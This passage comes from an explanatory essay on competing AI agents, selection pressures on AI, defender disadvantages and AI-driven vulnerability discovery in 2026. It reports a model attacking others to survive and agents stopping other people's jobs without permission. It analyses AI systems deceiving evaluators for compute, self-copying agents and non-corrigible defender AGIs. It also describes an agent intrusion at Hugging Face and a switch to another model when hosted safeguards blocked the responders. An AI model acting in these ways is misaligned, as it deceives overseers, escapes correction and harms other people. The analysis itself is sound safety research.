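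Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's behaviour as evidence of a real survival instinct, but the behaviour mostly disappeared after one sentence was added, so it is hard to distinguish from a guess about what kind of story the model is in. The instructions also told agents that they could "attack and kill" others for energy, which may have suggested the idea. The reported averages fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's results would be five attacks in six trials in one condition and one in six in the other. The paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive does not fit its own results well, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials. All of these models were well behind the best ones by late 2026.

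A newer experiment is closer to everyday competition between owners. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several people's requests drew on one limited resource, and compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each asked an agent to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget. One group's jobs needed 288 million tokens, but its budget was 100 million. Other settings involved a queue for adding code to a shared project, urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings.

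Teams did worse in all four settings. The table shows results for two Claude models when the agents could message each other. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible result. The clinic row covers scenarios where the facts arrived over several calls. It gives the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

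| Setting | Opus 5: one agent for everyone | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

Aggression was only a small part of the problem. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This gives some support to Hendrycks's view, because an owner who looked only at the total score would prefer the agents that overrode other people.

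Much of the damage was easy to repair. In the clinic, three instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 percent to 95.3 percent across all scenarios, compared with 84.3 percent for a single agent. Adding a team leader told to put the most valuable jobs first helped groups that shared a computing budget. But rival companies have no common manager to appoint a leader, and Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that systems that arise on their own may not have one.

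Agents can also waste a shared resource because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents asked for A and at least two asked for B. Giving each agent a different random number hardly changed total requests for A, which went from 160 to 158 out of 216. But it spread the choices within groups more evenly, and nine of the 24 groups finished all their jobs.

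None of these experiments tested whether selection favours harmful agents. Except in the Core War experiment, the researchers did not copy the successful agents and discard the others over many generations, so no trait could spread in the way Hendrycks describes. The Core War programs had no owners who could lose anything. A short simulation also cannot show whether people would lose their jobs, savings or political influence, because that depends on laws and institutions that the simulations leave out.

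### Owners can choose which agents to copy

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue against Hendrycks that selection could favour obedient AI systems, even in a ruthless market, if buyers want obedience. They compare AI systems to dogs, which are also a product of selection, though most do not try to dominate their owners. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and for many breeds they have chosen obedient and gentle animals. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, copy and sell, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild.

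Hendrycks anticipated this reply. A company may prefer a safe agent but choose a more ruthless one because its competitors will. Competition then determines the choice, even though a person makes it. Boudry and Friederich accept part of this argument, since some breeders want aggressive dogs and armies may want lethal AI. The reply works best where the buyer suffers from an agent's bad behaviour, as with an assistant that loses its owner's money, but fails where the harm falls on someone else, as with an agent that cheats its owner's competitors.

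Breeders can also make mistakes about what they are selecting. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each AI system's descendants receive. If a system can gain extra computing power by deceiving its evaluators, selection favours both real ability and deception. For example, suppose one system does work worth 100 and evaluators judge it correctly, while another does work worth 95 but makes it look like 105. If evaluators hand out computing power in proportion to the value they see, the ratio of the second system's descendants' computing power to that of the first's grows by 5 percent each generation. Starting from equal shares, the second system's descendants would have twice as much after about 14 generations.

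Boudry and Friederich object that a system would already need to be selfish to hide its selfishness. They also think developers would probably notice if deception increased gradually over many generations. The first objection does not apply to Harris's model, where a system only has to produce results that look better than they are. The second is stronger, but it depends on developers finding the deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgment. Such tests are practical for tasks such as writing a faster program, but harder to use for advice, management or research, where people often disagree about what good work is.

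The breeding comparison does not hold at all if agents copy themselves. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree that it could be very dangerous. Boudry repeated the point in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), arguing that the outcome depends on which traits selection favors and who controls reproduction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry notes that the researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) considers many stories of AI catastrophe wildly implausible, but still advises against giving agents the power to replicate. People on both sides therefore agree that self-copying agents could be dangerous, but disagree about agents that remain under their owners' control, as nearly all did at the end of 2026.

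### People might live on income from capital

People who own shares in an automated company receive its profits whether or not it employs anyone, so they do not need wages. A public fund could hold shares for everybody else. Kulveit and colleagues accept that income from capital or government payments might keep people well off while their share of wages falls towards zero.

This reply fails most obviously for people who own nothing. Many families have few savings apart from their home, and they would depend on a government deciding to give them a share. The reply could also fail if the prices of necessities rose faster than incomes. A family whose income from shares doubled would still be worse off if its rent, food and energy cost three times as much.

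Whether AI systems can own property themselves also matters. Suppose that capital earns 10 percent a year, and that people spend half of this income while AI systems spend nothing. People's wealth then grows by 5 percent a year and that of AI systems by 10 percent. If people start with 90 percent of all capital, their share falls to half after about 47 years, but their wealth has grown tenfold by then, so the decline would be slow and comfortable. If AI systems own nothing, even the profits that automated companies reinvest belong to people, and this decline does not happen. Goldstein's proposal to keep the peace by giving AI systems property rights would therefore have the drawback of letting them accumulate their own wealth.

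Legal ownership is not enough if the owners can no longer control what they own. Shareholders can dismiss a human chief executive whose results they dislike. They would find it much harder to replace an AI management system that nobody understood, particularly if it also wrote the reports they used to judge it.

### Laws could tax or limit growth

A government could tax the fastest-growing agents, limit their computing power or require people to approve certain decisions. In the growth example, a tax that cut the agents' monthly advantage from 10 percent to 5 percent would delay their reaching half of all resources from 48 months to 94. To keep their share from rising, the tax would have to remove the whole advantage.

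Governments are well placed to do this with lawful companies. Large data centres are hard to hide, use a lot of electricity and depend on a few chip makers. Agents that steal computing power would pay no tax, although removing infected copies could still limit their numbers.

Competition between countries is a more serious problem. As in Critch's story, a country with low taxes and loose rules could attract the companies that others tried to restrain. An agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips or host most data centres might prevent this, but each would gain by cheating if the others complied.

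Taxing AI profits to pay for everyone's income could also weaken people's political position. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state that gets most of its money from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Payments from shares that citizens hold in their own names would be harder to take away than an annual benefit, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could still change the law.

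Timing may be the hardest part. In the growth example, the faster agents hold only 9 percent of resources after two years, when most people are getting richer and a strict law would be unpopular. Two years later they hold about half, and their owners have far more money to spend on opposing such a law.

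## The view that well-behaved defenders would lose

Some researchers think defensive agents would lose to rogue agents, even if both sides had equally capable AI, because defenders have to respect constraints that criminals and rogue agents can ignore. For example, a hospital that finds an intruder on its network isn't allowed to break into the intruder's server, has to keep its patients' machines running while it investigates, and may need a manager's approval before it disconnects anything.

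### Why Byrnes expects good AI systems to fail

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful, well-meaning AGIs would often fail to stop a hostile one. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Byrnes gives four reasons: attack is easier than defence, people would not trust the good systems enough, defenders would be short of resources, and somebody would have to stop dangerous systems from existing.

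Defenders have to stop every attack that could do lasting harm, because an attacker may need only one success. If defenders stop 99 percent of attacks, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through. If they stop 99.9 percent, that chance falls to about 10 percent, but it rises to 63 percent after 1,000 attempts, and software makes repeated attempts easy.

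The arithmetic is a good argument about weapons that can kill millions of people at once but a poor one about ordinary hacking, because how much one successful attack matters depends on what it destroys. A company can restore a wiped server from a backup, so it can live with an occasional loss. Nobody can undo a nuclear war, and Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes Byrnes's main scenario as an early, all-out attack that sets off a full nuclear exchange.

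Getting people to trust a defensive agent is a problem even if it deserves their trust. To stop an attack that could start anywhere, the agent might need access to power stations, banks and military networks in many countries. The owners of those systems cannot tell whether it is aligned, and its developer's government might use the same access to spy on them. Each owner therefore has a sensible reason to refuse, which would leave a gap in the agent's defenses.

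*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* suggests the defender's job is even larger, using the example of an AI that guards a home. A rival could cut off the power or destroy the guard's processor with a laser, so Thiessen thinks the guard would have to control a hugely outsized part of the world. This is too strong as a general claim, because the electricity company guards its own lines and the police deal with people who aim lasers at houses. Many parties with limited powers can share the work of defence, although the home is then only as safe as the services it depends on.

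Defenders are short of resources partly because they want them for other things. A city has to pay for schools and hospitals as well as guards, while a rogue agent can put nearly everything it has into an attack. Even a defender that repelled every attack would not have stopped anyone from building the next attacker. To prevent that, it would have to interfere with people who had not yet harmed anyone.

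### The options Byrnes leaves open

Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems, and sees only extreme measures that might.

One option is to stop everyone, by force if necessary, from building AGI. Herd writes that this could involve hacking into rival projects to sabotage them, then watching closely for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear conflict. Even if it succeeded, people would lose whatever good AGI might have done.

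Another option is to hand the defence to AGIs that are friendly but not corrigible. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. A system that refused correction would never have to wait for permission, and an enemy could not disable it by deceiving or threatening the people in charge. But if its developers had got its goals slightly wrong, nobody could fix the mistake.

People could also build a large-scale defence after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. Survivors might accept surveillance and controls they would reject today. But this defence would come too late to prevent the catastrophe, which might not leave enough people or industry to build anything.

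Byrnes thinks none of these measures is likely, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous. The argument concerns attackers strong enough to threaten civilisation. Ordinary security may be enough against weaker ones, so the argument has more force the sooner rogue agents reach that strength.

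### Obedient AI in many hands

Byrnes worries about AI that escapes control. Herd thinks the danger could remain even if every AI obeyed its owner, because an owner might order an attack.

Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders from particular people, partly because those people like power and partly because obedience is probably easier to build than good values. These people probably won't use their AGIs to stop everyone else from building one, because that would be dangerous and take unusual nerve. More and more people would then command AGIs that can improve themselves. Eventually, somebody would tell one to hide, build its own factories (underground if necessary), and attack when it was ready.

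Herd compares the result to a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all would do better if they all cooperated. With only one round, nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards, so an owner who refuses to strike first loses to one who is willing to.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner had a 1 percent chance of ordering an attack in any year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 5 percent with five owners and about 40 percent with 50. With five owners, the chance would reach about 40 percent over ten years. This fits Herd's view that a handful of AGIs under a few governments might be survivable, but not indefinitely.

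Several readers of Herd's essay were unconvinced. One argued that if whoever attacks first wins, the first owner of an AGI could also stop everyone else from building one, which Herd considers too difficult. One reply was that this might succeed but be so bloody that decent owners would put it off, leaving it to the worst one. Another reader doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. Every owner's AGI might also warn against starting a fight likely to end in disaster for everyone.

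Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, and the world has so far survived with nine nuclear-armed states. One reader found this reassuring because each additional state gives an aggressor another to fear. But deterrence requires knowing whom to punish. A missile launch is hard to hide, while Herd's attacker stays hidden until it expects to win.

Herd hopes the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will see the danger, agree to stop its spread and share the benefits widely. Herd also suggests that a group of cooperating AGIs could watch for secret projects, perhaps using encryption to protect most people's privacy, but is unsure whether this is technically possible.

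### Limits that come from values and limits that come from institutions

In both arguments, restraint puts a defender at a disadvantage. But defenders hold back for different reasons, and they could drop some of their limits without losing much.

Some limits come from defenders' values, and defenders would keep these even with unlimited time and authority. An example is refusing to cut off a hospital's power to stop an intruder there. Other limits are institutional and come from how organisations make decisions, as when an engineer has to wait for a signature from a manager who is asleep.

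| Limit on the defender | Where it comes from | Could defenders relax it? | What that would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval to disconnect a machine | Institutions | Yes, by granting authority in advance | False alarms stop useful work |
| An AI provider's block on analysing malicious code | Institutions | Yes, for users whose identity the provider has checked | An impostor gets a capable tool |
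| The law against entering other people's computers | Both | Only narrowly, for instance with a court order | Damage to hijacked machines, and retaliation |
| Accepting correction from people | Both | Only by trusting the AI completely | Nobody can fix a mistake |
| Refusing to harm bystanders | Values | Not without giving up the purpose of defence | The defender becomes another attacker |

Slow approval is the easiest to fix. In an article for the SANS Institute, Rob T. Lee writes that a review of the Hugging Face attack, which he helped write, covers granting shutdown authority in advance and naming a human owner for each agent. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for its own models (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

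Some arithmetic shows where such a rule makes sense. Let q be the chance that an alert is real, D the damage if nobody acts, and C the cost of stopping something harmless. Stopping first and investigating later pays when

qD > (1 − q)C.

If a needless stop costs $50,000 and an unchecked intrusion costs $5 million, stopping at every alert saves money on average whenever more than about 1 percent of alerts are real. If a needless stop also costs $5 million, perhaps because it closes a factory, more than half of the alerts have to be real. An attacker who knew the defenders stopped at every alert could set off false alarms to make them shut themselves down.

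The law against entering other people's computers is much harder to relax, because it protects the owners of hijacked machines from the kind of damage that Welchia did in 2003. A court order naming particular machines would be safer than a general permission, but slower.

A model's values also do not necessarily constrain the person who runs it. One of Herd's readers pointed out that anyone can easily modify an open-weight model with good values so that it simply follows orders, without making it much less capable. Well-behaved defenders would therefore have to plan for opponents whose AI has no scruples.

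### The blocked tools at Hugging Face

Hugging Face ran into an institutional limit in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's detection system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. The responders then had to work out what the attacker had done from its log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys.

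They first sent this material to leading models hosted by AI companies, but the companies' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

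The responders switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran a compressed version on their own hardware. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days. Because they ran the model themselves, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

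The attacker did not have this problem. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced its models' refusals to test how well they could hack. The two sides therefore faced different rules partly because of a decision by OpenAI, which it could change in future tests.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. His conclusion would follow if safeguards stopped few attackers, but the best hosted models are usually stronger than the ones a criminal can download, and safeguards keep that extra ability from people who have not verified their identity. Hugging Face said that its experience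 was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Rules can also take away a defender's fallback. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models when the attack became public. A law-abiding company would have to stop using GLM-5.2 under such a ban, while attackers could keep using the copies they already had.

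The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders at a bad moment, but weak evidence that well-behaved defenders lose, because Hugging Face contained the attack without breaking into anyone's computers. The block came during the investigation, after the attack had been detected, and the responders found a substitute model. A company without spare chips or staff who knew how to run a large model might have waited much longer for one.

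### How developers give defenders access

Hugging Face's responders needed some way to show that they were defenders. OpenAI had announced a scheme for this in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) in February, five months earlier, but didn't add Hugging Face until after the attack.

OpenAI now offers two main levels of access. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, including incident response and malware analysis, which the responders had been trying to do. Daybreak Red covers authorised break-in tests and requires separate approval and stronger checks. Under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security firms can also use the models on behalf of customers, who never get direct access themselves. Depending on the work, the safeguards include identity checks, an agreed scope, logging and human oversight.

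Anthropic revised its own scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, in October. It has three levels, and individuals can apply for the lowest, which covers incident response, by proving their identity and describing their security work. Organisations that want to run break-in tests also need background checks and evidence of their experience, and an in-house team has to confirm that somebody with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Anthropic has relaxed an institutional limit but kept one that comes from values. Every level forbids the mass destruction of data or devices, so an approved defender would not be allowed to do what BrickerBot did.

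Slow approval is still a weakness. Anthropic aims to decide on requests for basic defensive access within two days and for break-in testing within two weeks, though high demand was delaying the break-in testing reviews. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about four days, according to the SANS Institute, so a company that applied for basic access on the first day might have waited through half of it.

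Anthropic warns that even approved users may still run into some blocks. It also generally requires them to let it retain their data, so they would lose the privacy that Hugging Face gained by running its own model. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Lee advises testing an open-weight model before an emergency and using that as the fallback, rather than relying on an exception process.

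Anthropic has tried to avoid some of the risk by giving customers the results of a model's work instead of the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but cannot ask it to write an attack. A person has to approve every repair. This arrangement suits routine maintenance better than an unfamiliar intrusion, where responders don't know what they will need to ask.

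Money is another barrier, particularly for volunteers who maintain widely used software. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits to help secure open-source projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help to organisations with few resources. OpenAI later promised Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price to every government body whose identity it could verify.

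These programmes give defenders a temporary lead. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman says the company began releasing its hacking-related capabilities only to trusted defenders to put them ahead of attackers. He says other companies have since released open-weight models with such capabilities. If open models trail by about four months, a defender who spends two of those months waiting for approval loses half the lead.

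### What well-behaved defenders have in their favour

Defenders can set traps before an attacker arrives. Lee recommends scattering fake accounts, passwords and servers through a network, because AI agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. If one in five of the passwords an intruder finds is fake, and it has to use ten to reach its target, it would avoid all the fakes only 11 percent of the time. A defender may therefore need to catch only one of the many steps in an attack, even though an attacker may need just one attack to succeed.

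A warning from a defensive system only helps if someone notices it. noze reports that Hugging Face's systems produced warnings during the intrusion but rated them too low, so nobody saw the whole attack as it happened. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, on any day of the week.

Owning the hardware helps with recovery because an attacker cannot stop the owner from erasing a machine, though the attacker can try to return. Hugging Face's responders had trouble telling leftover test code from real malicious programs, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. They could do this without understanding everything the attacker had done.

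Defenders can also share what they learn. Hugging Face published its account within days. After OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw, OpenAI told the software's maker about it, so one discovery could lead to repairs for every customer. Attackers read such notices too, as the AI worm did in the 2026 experiment, so publishing helps most where owners install repairs quickly.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun relies on defenders being stronger. In an interview recorded before a 2023 debate on AI's dangers and transcribed by The Hub, he said that people have had countermeasures against bad actors "since day one", and that good people would have powerful AI as well. Byrnes objected in *Munk AI debate* that if nobody knows how to align powerful AI, there would be no good AI to do the defending. The July attack gives Byrnes some support, since the agents came from a company that was trying to make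 its models safe. But GLM-5.2 did what Hugging Face's responders asked, so current AI is reliable enough for at least some defensive work.

More agents do not automatically make either side stronger. Some of the attacking agents at Hugging Face got in each other's way, and one group complained that another had blocked its work and ignored requests to pause. Defenders can also waste effort if they all examine the same popular program while nobody looks after an obscure one.

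Early rogue agents may also be weak, which would give people time to learn. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might attack as soon as it had even a small chance of winning. It might also overestimate its chances, or want much less than control of the world. Failed attacks could persuade people to improve their defences without the catastrophe that Byrnes thinks might be necessary.

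However, the agents that people catch early would mostly be impatient and careless. An agent that expected to keep running, or that had already secured its own computing power, could wait, and defenders who had beaten a series of weak attackers might be badly prepared for it.

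## Can defensive agents find and close weaknesses fast enough?

Defenders cannot count on a patient attacker to make careless mistakes, so they have to close weaknesses before it can use them. Whether they have the resources to do so depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed for defence with those needed for attack. Most of the recent evidence is about computer security.

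### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The balance does not have to be a fixed number. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides invest more. Let D be the defender's investment, and let A be the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of success, such as a 50 percent chance of getting in. One of their measures of the balance is

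D/A.

A higher ratio means attack is easier. If a company spends $1 million on security and an attacker needs $200,000 for an even chance of success, the ratio is 5. If the company doubles its spending and the attacker then needs $1 million, the ratio falls to 2.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border achieves little because attackers can go around it. Completing the wall therefore much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army went around it. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have been much safer.

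In their models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours attack while investment is low and defence once it is high enough.

As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it independently. Each finds a share p of the flaws, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws it found and the defender missed, which is 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws on average.

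| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 21 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 70% | 21 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

Better tools for both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. But the defender has to find far more than half to be safe. Even when each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of having at least one it can use.

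A program that never changes has a limited number of flaws, so a defender will eventually find all the discoverable ones and leave nothing to exploit, according to an article in War on the Rocks. But most programs do change. If developers add 20 flaws a month and a monthly search removes half of those present, the program will eventually have 40 flaws before each search and 20 after it. A search that removes 90 percent would leave about two, but another 20 would arrive the next month, so it is worth checking new code before release as well as searching old code.

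### Finding flaws

DARPA, a research agency of the US military, tested AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

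General-purpose models were soon finding flaws in some of the world's most heavily tested software. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

Mozilla then built its own system for finding security flaws, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. In earlier trials, models had raised too many false alarms to be useful. The new system makes the model write and run a test that triggers the suspected flaw, which filters out most false alarms. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423. One flaw that Mozilla fixed was 20 years old.

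Firefox shows no sign yet of running out of flaws. Mozilla said in the same account that it had not found them all. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 previously unknown flaws and suggested repairs, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) counted 167 security fixes in a single release at the end of October. But newer models may be finding flaws that no attacker could have found a year earlier, so continued discoveries don't necessarily mean that Firefox is as easy to attack as before.

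The flaws that AI finds also tend to be serious. Google's analysis found that they are more likely than other flaws to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine (reported in Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*).

Some of the best protection came from design changes Mozilla had made earlier. In recent years, researchers had broken out of Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, by tampering with certain shared objects in the code. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of fixing each case. It later saw in its logs that the AI models had tried this route many times without success.

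### Writing repairs

AI has made finding flaws much cheaper, but people still do a lot of the repair work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. By November, security repairs took 27 percent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何's *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (2026). Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 flaws in June. Both browsers have large paid teams, which many widely used open-source programs lack.

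Repairs can also wait in a queue. If a model finds 100 flaws a month in a program whose volunteers can repair 30, the backlog grows by 70 a month. An attacker with a similar model could find the same unrepaired flaws. For such a project, an AI that writes good repairs would help more than one that finds more flaws.

### Installing repairs

A repair protects people only once it is installed on their machines, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out how to exploit the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between a repair's publication and its installation the "patch gap".

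Researchers tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August, could turn published security fixes into attacks before users received the fixes. The model used Mozilla's fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page. The researchers could not do the same with Chrome, though Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that a stronger model or better instructions might change that.

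Stronger models can do this even without the source code. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose code is not public, and it built complete attacks from 8 of them. It also built 8 attacks from 18 Firefox repairs. This work used to need scarce experts, so owners often had some time to install a repair before an attack appeared.

Suppose 10,000 servers on the internet share a flaw, and their owners repair half of the remaining ones each week. After t days, the number still exposed is

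10,000 × 2^(−t/7).

About 510 servers are still exposed after 30 days, so attackers who need a month to build an attack can reach only those. If an AI model builds the attack in one day, they can reach about 9,060.

| Days until an attack exists | Servers exposed if half are repaired each week | Servers exposed if half are repaired each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,060 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 7,430 | 1,250 |
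| 7 | 5,000 | 78 |
| 14 | 2,500 | fewer than 1 |
| 30 | 510 | fewer than 1 |

To leave only 510 servers exposed after one day, owners would have to repair half of the remaining exposed servers every 5.6 hours. They could do that with automatic updates, but not if a person had to approve each update at a weekly meeting.

An attacker also needs only some of the servers. If a company has 40 servers and each has a 5 percent chance of still being exposed, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one is. The risk is lower if the company repairs all its servers together, as many do. The last few hundred servers may also stay exposed for years because nobody looks after them.

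Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders only if people install the repairs quickly enough. Otherwise, each repair points attackers to a flaw they might not have found themselves. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla has shortened Firefox's release cycle since September 2026. The Record reports that the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has told all organisations to prepare for a "patch wave".

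### When hurried repairs cause outages

Installing repairs quickly is risky because a repair can break the system it is meant to protect. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had occurred. It also reported that organisations were racing to repair flaws found by AI, and that the US director of national intelligence blamed this work for the National Security Agency's outage. The same month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the large number of newly found flaws could cause more outages if companies handled them badly.

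Whether a company should test a repair before installing it depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose five days of testing would reduce the chance that the repair causes a $200,000 outage from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, saving $3,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $5 million and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening on any given day, waiting five days costs about $25,000 on average, so the company should install the repair immediately. If the daily chance is 0.01 percent, waiting costs only about $2,500, and testing first is slightly better. AI that turns repairs into attacks within a day raises the risk for many companies from the lower level to the higher one, which makes immediate installation the better choice.

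Companies can avoid part of this dilemma by installing a repair on a few machines, watching them for an hour and then installing it on the rest. Defensive agents could watch the machines and undo a repair that causes trouble.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

A search can find flaws but cannot show that none are left. Formal verification can rule out particular kinds of flaw by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. This used to take an enormous amount of work. The proofs for the seL4 operating-system core took 20 person-years.

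AI models are well suited to writing proofs for formal verification, even though they make mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* that a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again, so it does not matter if the model sometimes writes nonsense.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did this with a partner, Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first. One proven library can protect every program that relies on the proven part.

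The proofs are limited in scope. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips, cannot crash with a memory error. It applies only to inputs up to a certain size and to programs that do one thing at a time. A proof about memory errors also does not rule out other mistakes, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, and no proof about software stops a thief who has a valid password.

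Program size also limits formal verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers it more likely to succeed on widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and recommends other measures for larger ones. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* is more optimistic, arguing that AI could let developers prove that flaws are absent instead of racing to repair them. Galois sells this kind of work, but its argument is sound for code that people can specify precisely.

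Proofs leave fewer flaws to find. If they ruled out 70 of the 100 flaws in the earlier example, the attacker would have at most 7.5 usable flaws on average, instead of 25. Owners would also have fewer urgent repairs to install.

### What attackers did in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used agent software designed for authorised break-in tests. They ran it on cheap open-weight models or on commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. These agents search more thoroughly than human attackers, learn from each failure immediately and cost little to run.

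Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That pace works out to about 1,600 reports a month, at least eight times as many as in the spring. AI probably contributed to many of the breaches, but the total does not show how many.

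On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) also reports that the US civilian cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI did not say how many incidents there were, and people still chose the targets.

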